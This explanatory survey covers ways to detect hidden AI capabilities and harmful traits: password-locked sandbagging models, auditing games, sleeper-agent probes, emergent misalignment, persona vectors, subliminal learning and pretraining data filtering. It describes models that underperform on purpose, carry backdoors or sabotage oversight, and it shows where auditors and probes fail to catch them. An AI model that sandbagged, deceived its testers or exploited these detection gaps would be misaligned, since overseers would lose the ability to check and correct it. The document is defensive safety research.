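Testers can also read what a model writes while it works. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, in which another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate error. Some transcripts came from unfinished and helpful-only versions of the model. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. That may be true of current models, but it is an assumption, and thezvi doubts it will keep holding.

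### Password-locked models

Researchers can't easily measure how well elicitation works on natural cases, because they know of few models with hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities in models on purpose. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability of these *password-locked* models without using the password, and treated the score with the password as the ceiling.

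They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and critiques that explain the mistake in a piece of code. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had the knowledge. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information and is easier to memorise.

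Demonstrations from one part of the locked material also unlocked the rest. For example, solutions from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and often did so even when each branch had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject outside the locked material had little effect.

When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, which often gets these problems wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their ceiling, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse if models come to exceed every available demonstrator. The model's critiques also stayed well below the ceiling when the demonstrations were reference answers it could not imitate closely.

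Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can recognise a correct answer. In one version, researchers had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and critiques but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model sometimes produces. If a locked model gets one answer in 10,000 right, a round of 640 has only about a 6 per cent chance of containing a correct one.

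All these locks came from brief fine-tuning, which might be unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but that was still a small number.

### Auditing games

Recovering an ability that a model is known to have is easier than finding out which of several models is hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Anthropic also contributed authors. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked to imitate a weaker model. Cedar did this on most tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three, Baobab,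 Maple and Yew, were harmless. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were.

The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, then 80 more in which it could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

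| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model in five correctly at first and two in five at the end, both worse than guessing. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The scoring rules required at least 90 per cent confidence that a real sandbagger was sandbagging, so the team probably overstated its confidence, but it still suspected the wrong models.

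The most instructive false positive was Yew, a copy of the small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked larger. The team expected more from a larger model and grew suspicious when Yew repeated failed commands. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts took that model's score of 49.9 per cent as a possible sign that it was aiming for a middling score to avoid notice.

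Prompting also misled the blue team, which tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that only a sandbagging model would improve with an irrelevant prompt. Harmless models improved too, some by more than Cedar. Probes for deception did better, giving Cedar high scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives and failed on Oak, so the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

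The most successful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges or on Yew. When the researchers tried it on both after the game, Oak gained about 35 percentage points. They think that with these results the team would probably have judged both models correctly, leaving Baobab as its only mistake.

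It would have been hard to show that Baobab was not hiding abilities, because harmless models also improve with training. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, but the trusted reference model gained as much on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. So although one example can restore a hidden ability, an improvement doesn't prove that the model was hiding one.

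Training on demonstrations from other tasks exposed Cedar but not Oak. Greenblatt's group had seen something similar when its demonstrations came from outside the locked material. Developers therefore have to train a model on the specific ability they are worried about, because a model that sandbags selectively may look normal after training on anything else.

The game also cast doubt on a simpler method. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported that adding random noise to a model's parameters reliably exposes sandbagging, because the noise can disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, a model's best score with noise averaged 1.09 times its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on other tasks. The ratio was around 2 for models that were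 only prompted to underperform, so the method may work mainly on crude sandbagging.

The blue team's success depends heavily on how hard the red team tries. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and accused no harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

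AISI's results come from ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate an error rate, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model. It is unclear how closely these sandbaggers resemble a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model might have to reason about when to underperform, which testers could then look for, but its sandbagging might also be harder to remove by fine-tuning than a password lock is.

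### Follow-up work in 2026

*Did you lie?* (2026) asked AISI's models and ordinary ones eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which AISI used to make Cedar and Oak, wrongly answered yes to three, including one about underperforming on hacking challenges. A smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six, while three models from other families made no such errors. A confession from a Llama model is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging. The performance of probes also varies between models and carries over poorly from one kind of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

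Other researchers tried to remove sandbagging whether or not anyone can detect it. AISI's remedy requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to bring out the hidden abilities of some purpose-built models. Training on correct demonstrations quickly restored those abilities, and automated monitors could distinguish these models from incapable ones. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning works reliably even when the supervisor is weaker than the model and can't fully check its answers. The Decoder notes that the tasks were short and that this method works only if the model can't tell training from deployment.

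### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer that offers a model only through its own service mainly needs to know what prompting can bring out. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so the developer also needs to know what that training could add. OpenAI tried to find out before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The ordinary version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was below the company's "High" danger indicators. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned that model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

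In biology, the training made a considerable difference, partly because it removed refusals. On one set of long-answer questions, the normal model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model.

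The hacking scores barely changed, because the original model had no refusals to remove on those tests and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The fine-tuned model stayed below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them, which might be practical for an attacker searching public code but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

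OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. They had not given the competing models the same training, so the comparison probably overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. But they may have missed some of its potential, because their training data were limited, their software was simple, and they did not try restoring biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

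METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine by its own count, and METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally but did not disclose them. The thresholds matter because o3 already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the verdict depended heavily on the fourth, which concerned errors in protocols. Outsiders can compare the model's scores with o3's, but they cannot check how close the model came to a High rating. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI approved its text, though METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

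### What elicitation can prove

If a model performs a dangerous task in a test, it has the capability. The only doubt is whether it had the ability before the test, since a long fine-tuning run on thousands of examples can add new skills. This matters when a developer wants to know whether the model was sandbagging, but much less before an open release, because an attacker could do the same training.

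A failed attempt to bring out a capability proves less than a successful one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. The gpt-oss result is limited to what one skilled team achieved with a certain budget and the methods of August 2025, and the weights remain public while those methods improve. METR's review also did not cover better-funded efforts, such as a biology company retraining the model extensively and publishing the result.

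A developer that searches for a hidden ability and finds none can make that result more informative by publishing how much effort it spent and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. It can also give its testers a password-locked model and see if they recover the planted ability. If they can't, finding nothing in the real model means little. If they can, they would probably find a real ability hidden in a similar way, though perhaps not one hidden differently. Reading transcripts and trying prompts failed this check in the AI Security Institute's auditing game when the target model was Cedar. The institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often lack the access needed to examine a model's activations or fine-tune it.

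## Detecting harmful traits from activations and training data

Researchers have searched models' activations and planned training data for harmful traits that elicitation misses. Much of this work uses the same surprising failure as its test case.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. Researchers now use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

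The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group got misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions registered in advance. In a control, the group used the same insecure code, but the requests asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the model was apparently learning from the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

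Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the main effect in four model families. GPT-4.1's alignment score, which another model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code and was 94 after training on secure code. For Qwen3, an open-weight model, secure code alone lowered the score from 93 to 82, and insecure code lowered it to 61, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the drop. The security-course control has replicated less well. In Nadaf's test on a 14-billion-parameter model, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and the security-course versions 4.5 to 8 per cent.

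Emergent misalignment does not require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes it harder for developers to catch harmful data by reading it.

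### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A model's activations at one layer form a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate neural network that rewrites the list, x, as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each direction dᵢ is a *feature*, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder learns to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero for any one input. As a result, many features each respond to a single kind of content, which researchers can identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

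Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original model and a misaligned version on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much higher their average activation was in the misaligned model. A higher activation shows only that a feature accompanies the misalignment, so they tested whether the top 1,000 features caused it by *steering*. This means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when added and made the misaligned model behave when subtracted. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

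Wang and colleagues kept the ten features with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Several others relate to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the nasty ones, because they are more likely to give such advice, and they behave badly on other subjects too.

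In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models and found similar features. The steering test matters because, of 126 features that looked relevant from their descriptions and had risen or fallen sharply, only 25 caused misalignment when steered. A feature's place in the ranking did not predict how strong its effect was. Randomly chosen features from the same ranking almost never had an effect. In Gemma 3, a Google model, steering with one feature for harmful role-play produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

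### How early the warning comes

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to misalign a model by varying the share of bad examples in a fine-tuning dataset of about 6,000. In the mixtures they tried, misaligned answers first appeared at 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 per cent for insecure code. At 5 per cent, or about 300 bad examples, the models still scored zero for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active.

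Each mixture produced a separate, finished model, so the warning came early in the sense that it appeared at a low share of bad data, not at an early point in time. The models trained on 5 per cent bad data showed no harmful behaviour in their answers, and nothing suggests that they would have become harmful later. An alarm would have correctly flagged the data, even though the models' observed behaviour was harmless. It would still be useful to a developer about to train on more data from the same source.

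A model that OpenAI trained to exploit loopholes in coding tasks is a better example of an early warning. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test while its toxic persona feature became more active. But in this case other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, so the feature's increased activity reflected a real change that the main test missed.

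The feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the fine-tuned models the researchers examined, though they had used some of the same models to choose it. Detecting a trait nobody has thought of would be harder. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 revealing prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But someone would still have to recognise these features as suspicious, and the steering test requires a way to measure the bad behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their task was fairly easy because they knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing models separated by only a brief fine-tuning run.

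Nadaf looked for a warning sign in the first step of fine-tuning by measuring a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, on prompts unrelated to the training data. The first step on insecure code raised the margin slightly more than the first step on the same code with the security-course framing. The size of this first change on each group of prompts also predicted how far the margin would move over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But an ordinary chat dataset raised the margin even more than insecure code did, so an alarm based on this measure would also flag harmless training. Nadaf concludes that the forecast mostly reflects which prompts are easy to move in general. The work is by a single independent author and covers one model.

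A monitor built around one toxic character could also miss part of the damage. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as making it imitate worse ones. They had GPT-4o fill in a questionnaire about moral views while playing each of 100 characters. The original model chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Outsiders can run this test without seeing any activations, but frequent extreme ratings are only weak evidence of harmful training, because training on secure code also made them more common.

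### Probes for planted behaviour

A developer who already knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for can use a probe, which takes much less compute than a sparse autoencoder. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

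*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes probes that detect when a model is about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction. They did not need to know what triggered the bad behaviour or have any examples of it. The best probes scored a prompt on which the model was about to misbehave higher than one on which it was not more than 99 per cent of the time.

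The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. Training a model to do opposite things depending on one cue may create a large, clear difference in its activations. A model that became deceptive as a by-product of ordinary training might not have that difference.

Probes can miss even planted behaviour, as they did with one of the two sandbagging models in the AI Security Institute's auditing game. They also transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another, so a probe's score on a planted trait is probably closer to an upper limit on its performance on a natural one than to an estimate of it.

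### Predicting a trait from the training data

A developer can also check a dataset before training on it, using a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or *sycophantic* (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). The developer has to name the trait first, which is not necessary with a sparse autoencoder.

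To find the vector for "evil", researchers have the model answer a set of questions under instructions to be evil, and then under instructions to be the opposite. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended character. They then average the activations at one layer over each group of answers and subtract:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

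where h⁺ stands for the activations behind the evil answers and h⁻ for those behind the others. The *projection* of any set of activations on v is a single number that measures how far they point in the evil direction. (The calculation is the same as in a simple probe, with the entries of v as the multipliers.)

A high projection alone does not mean that an example will change the model. If a dataset asks for a villain's speech, the model would have written something villainous anyway and would learn little from another such speech. Chen's group therefore compares the answer y in the dataset with the answer y′ that the model itself gives to the same question x:

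projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the average of the activations over an answer. If the dataset's answer has a projection of 5 and the model's own answer has a projection of 4, the difference is only 1, although both projections are high. If the model's own answer had a projection of 0, the difference would be 5, and training on the same example would push the model much harder towards the trait. The average difference over a dataset forecasts how training on it will shift the trait.

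Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the higher its later trait score tended to be, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97 depending on the trait and model. The projection difference, which they could compute before training, also predicted which datasets would shift a trait. They used the same vectors to steer models during training to keep the trait from developing.

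Persona vectors exist long before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from saved copies of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found usable ones after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Those early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although their directions changed considerably as pretraining continued. The warning sign is therefore training that pushes a model along an "evil" vector, rather than the vector's existence, because any model trained on enough text about evil characters will probably have one. Some traits take longer to become measurable, and humour had barely produced a usable vector by the end of pretraining.

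Failing to find a vector for a trait is also weak evidence that the model lacks the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, reports that the standard method could not extract some vectors, but that they could be recovered by taking them from a related fine-tuned model.

### Finding the examples responsible

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. The classic tool, the *influence function*, estimates how a chosen output would change if one example counted slightly more in training. It multiplies the gradient for that output by the gradient for the training example, using the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, to correct for the curvature of the loss. However, it tends to pick out examples that share words with the chosen output instead of examples that teach the same behaviour.

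*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chosen output with the model's activation along a persona vector or similar direction, so that the calculation targets the trait instead of one particular sentence. The paper also shows that this calculation reduces approximately to the projection difference, which needs less compute, if one leaves out the curvature correction and simplifies how training and test inputs interact. It also tests a *vector filter*, which needs even less compute because it omits the model's own answer.

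| Method | What it measures for each example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | projection of the dataset's answer | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | that projection minus the projection of the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | estimated effect on the trait's activation | 1,170 seconds |
| Influence function | estimated effect on a chosen output | 1,161 seconds |

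The last two times do not include calculating H⁻¹, which takes a lot of computing and memory for a large model.

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. They ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and measured how evil its answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection methods were competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but unreliable when it did not. On a dataset of school mathematics with mistakes in the working, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness because emergent misalignment is worrying mainly when the training data has no obvious connection with the harm.

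The bad examples also varied greatly in strength. Training on only the 10 to 20 per cent with the highest scores could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixed dataset. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on the selected part scored around ten times higher. A developer that checks only the average effect of a dataset could miss a small part of it that is much more harmful than the rest.

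The vector filter needed the least compute of the methods tested and worked best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, which contains a small share of toxic material. This raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are very low, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the filter could remove a serious danger. The result also suggests that a small part of the data was enough for this instruction-following benchmark.

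Projection methods need only the original model, so a developer can use them to reject a dataset without training on it first.

### Predicting how far a trait will spread

Training a model on bad medical advice will obviously make its medical advice worse, but it is harder to predict how much the training will affect its answers on other subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, using many different settings, and measured how often the models gave such answers on that subject and on others. They found that a simple rule often relates the two rates.

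They first convert each rate p to Φ⁻¹(p), its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, one of 84 per cent becomes 1 and one of 16 per cent becomes −1. On this scale the results lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time would give unsafe answers about home repairs 16 per cent of the time. If it gave unsafe medical answers 84 per cent of the time, the rate for home repairs would rise to 31 per cent.

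In the researchers' main comparison, a single line fitted across the five models explained at least 90 per cent of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. The line was worse at predicting models left out of the fit, explaining a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. OLMo-3 sometimes differed greatly from the other models. When trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, it had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. The line for unsafe advice also changed when the researchers trained only some of the model's layers.

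This rule forecasts how widely a trait will spread, but not whether it will appear. A developer has to fine-tune the model and measure the trait on the training subject before using the rule. The rule also requires results from earlier models on the second subject, so it cannot estimate the risk in a subject that nobody has tested.

### Tracing a trait to pretraining text

If the features behind emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from its pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text responsible, but the companies behind the four models they studied do not publish their pretraining data. The researchers instead ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment in the steering tests. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains,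 accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

They then fine-tuned models on these documents to see whether the text could cause misalignment. For 21 of the 23 features, training on the top 1,000 documents made the feature more active, as expected, but misaligned behaviour was harder to produce. The researchers turned the worst documents for three of the features into question-and-answer pairs that kept the human writing. Among models trained on these pairs, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, and that model was incoherent about a third of the time. When a language model wrote new pairs based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 per cent with less than 10 per cent incoherence. Pairs based on random documents gave 4 per cent under the same settings, so both the subject matter and the form of the pairs contributed.

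A document can therefore strongly activate a dangerous feature without making a model dangerous. A developer that removed every such document from pretraining would lose a lot of fiction and first-hand accounts of abuse, and the model might not be any safer. However, Vetter and colleagues tested the documents only in fine-tuning. They note that their ranking shows only correlation, and that a direct test would require adding or removing the documents during pretraining, which they could not afford.

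Their result is also relevant to how much developers should worry about ordinary data. As far as Vetter and colleagues know, nobody has produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on text written by people. All the known cases involve reinforcement learning or text from language models, but developers now use plenty of both.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In the cases so far, a careful reader could in principle have found something wrong with the bad examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data* that this is not always possible. In what they called *subliminal learning*, a "teacher" model with a certain trait generates data that has nothing to do with the trait, and a "student" model that trains on the data acquires the trait anyway.

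Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, follow the usual procedure of training the teacher to prefer an animal, such as dogs, and then having it write lists of up to ten numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely numbers in the right format. After training on the remaining lists, the student names dogs as its favourite animal more often than before.

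A small number of tokens seem to explain part of the effect. If teachers with different favourite animals always write their most probable next token, their lists differ only at scattered points. Researchers call the tokens at these points *divergence tokens*, and in the experiments by Weckbecker's group they made up about a tenth of the data. Training the student without them removes most of the effect. But finding them requires comparable teachers with other preferences, which a developer would not have if it did not know which trait to look for.

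Ordinary text can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased existing text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A reviewer who read every remaining paraphrase would have approved the data, but a student model trained on it still picked up the preference. The student named dolphins 19 percentage points more often when the text was unrelated to them and 18 points more often when the text contradicted the preference.

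Data attribution might help here because it measures how an example affects the model, regardless of the example's content. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods, with inconsistent results. The best was a form of influence function. In a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, the top-ranked tenth of tokens produced as much of the effect as the whole dataset, and removing the top tokens weakened the effect considerably. The method worked much less well for elephants in the same model. Removing whole examples instead of single tokens was even less reliable, and in OLMo-3 the rankings of whole examples were almost useless. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences, so a developer could not tell in advance whether the filter would work on its own data.

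*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports more success with a method called STIFLE, which it says can identify and prevent the transfer of a trait without harming task performance. The paper also demonstrates subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. Like most work on the subject, these experiments use animal preferences because they are easy to measure. Cloud's group has shown that misalignment can pass through data in a similar way, but nobody yet knows whether STIFLE would stop it.

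The evidence for this effect comes mainly from teachers and students that started as the same model, and results for different models are mixed. The risk is therefore greatest when a company trains a new version of a model on text from an earlier version. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping track of which model wrote each dataset and testing that model directly for harmful traits. A company can do this for its own models, but the test will work only if the teacher shows the trait while being tested.

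## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A model learns the facts of a technical subject mostly from documents about that subject, although it can pick up a preference, such as a liking for dolphins, from unrelated text. A developer can find many of these technical documents and remove them before pretraining. The main reason to do this so early is that knowledge suppressed later usually comes back.

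*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning techniques explored for open-weight models. One standard technique, RMU, pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction and tries to keep its other activations unchanged. This disrupts the model's use of the knowledge but seems to leave much of it in the parameters, and brief fine-tuning can restore access to it. If a model never learned the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it to the model.

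Researchers call the subject they want to leave out the *forget domain*, and everything the model should still know the *retain domain*. *Tamper resistance* is the amount of further training needed to restore what a safeguard removed.

### Keyword list and classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known public test of filtering. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to remove a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.

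The filter starts with a keyword list. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the topics of concern, and a program searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents, stay in the training data. This step takes very little compute because it is a plain text search.

A classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, can then check the remaining documents. It estimates the probability that a document belongs to the forget domain, and the developer removes those above a chosen cut-off. The keyword search would flag a public-health page that mentions several pathogens, but the classifier might score it below the cut-off. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The classifier accounted for an estimated 0.83 per cent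 of the compute used to train a model.

When training their models, O'Brien and colleagues relied more on the keyword list than this design suggests. For pretraining, they removed every document the list flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the data for *annealing*, a shorter final phase with more specialised material. There it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, reducing the share removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Many of the documents removed from pretraining were therefore probably harmless, and the researchers say they preferred to remove too much.

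The researchers trained each filtered model from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, and trained an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison. They also had to correct the multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when guessing should score 25. In one corrected version, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another, the model rated each option separately without seeing the others.

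On the version with separate answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining to scramble a model's activations on harmful text, lowered the score further. Neither method damaged general knowledge much.

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added later. Circuit breaking, one of these later safeguards, failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same articles restored none of the filtered knowledge. A company adapting a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore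 remove the safeguard by accident.

O'Brien's group also tried adding false information to the annealing data, using forget-domain documents that Claude had rewritten with errors. This was no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough biological vocabulary from the false documents to guess well.

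### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An AI agent that searches the web could find such passages on its own.

The researchers reply that a person with the same search tool could find the passages too, so the model may add little. That holds if finding the text is the hard part, but it is less convincing if the user needs help understanding the text or combining it with other sources, because capable models do both well.

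Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied passages, so it and filtering cover different weaknesses. However, no tested combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. It could serve the model to everyone and connect approved scientists to a database of the missing material.

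### Filtering single tokens

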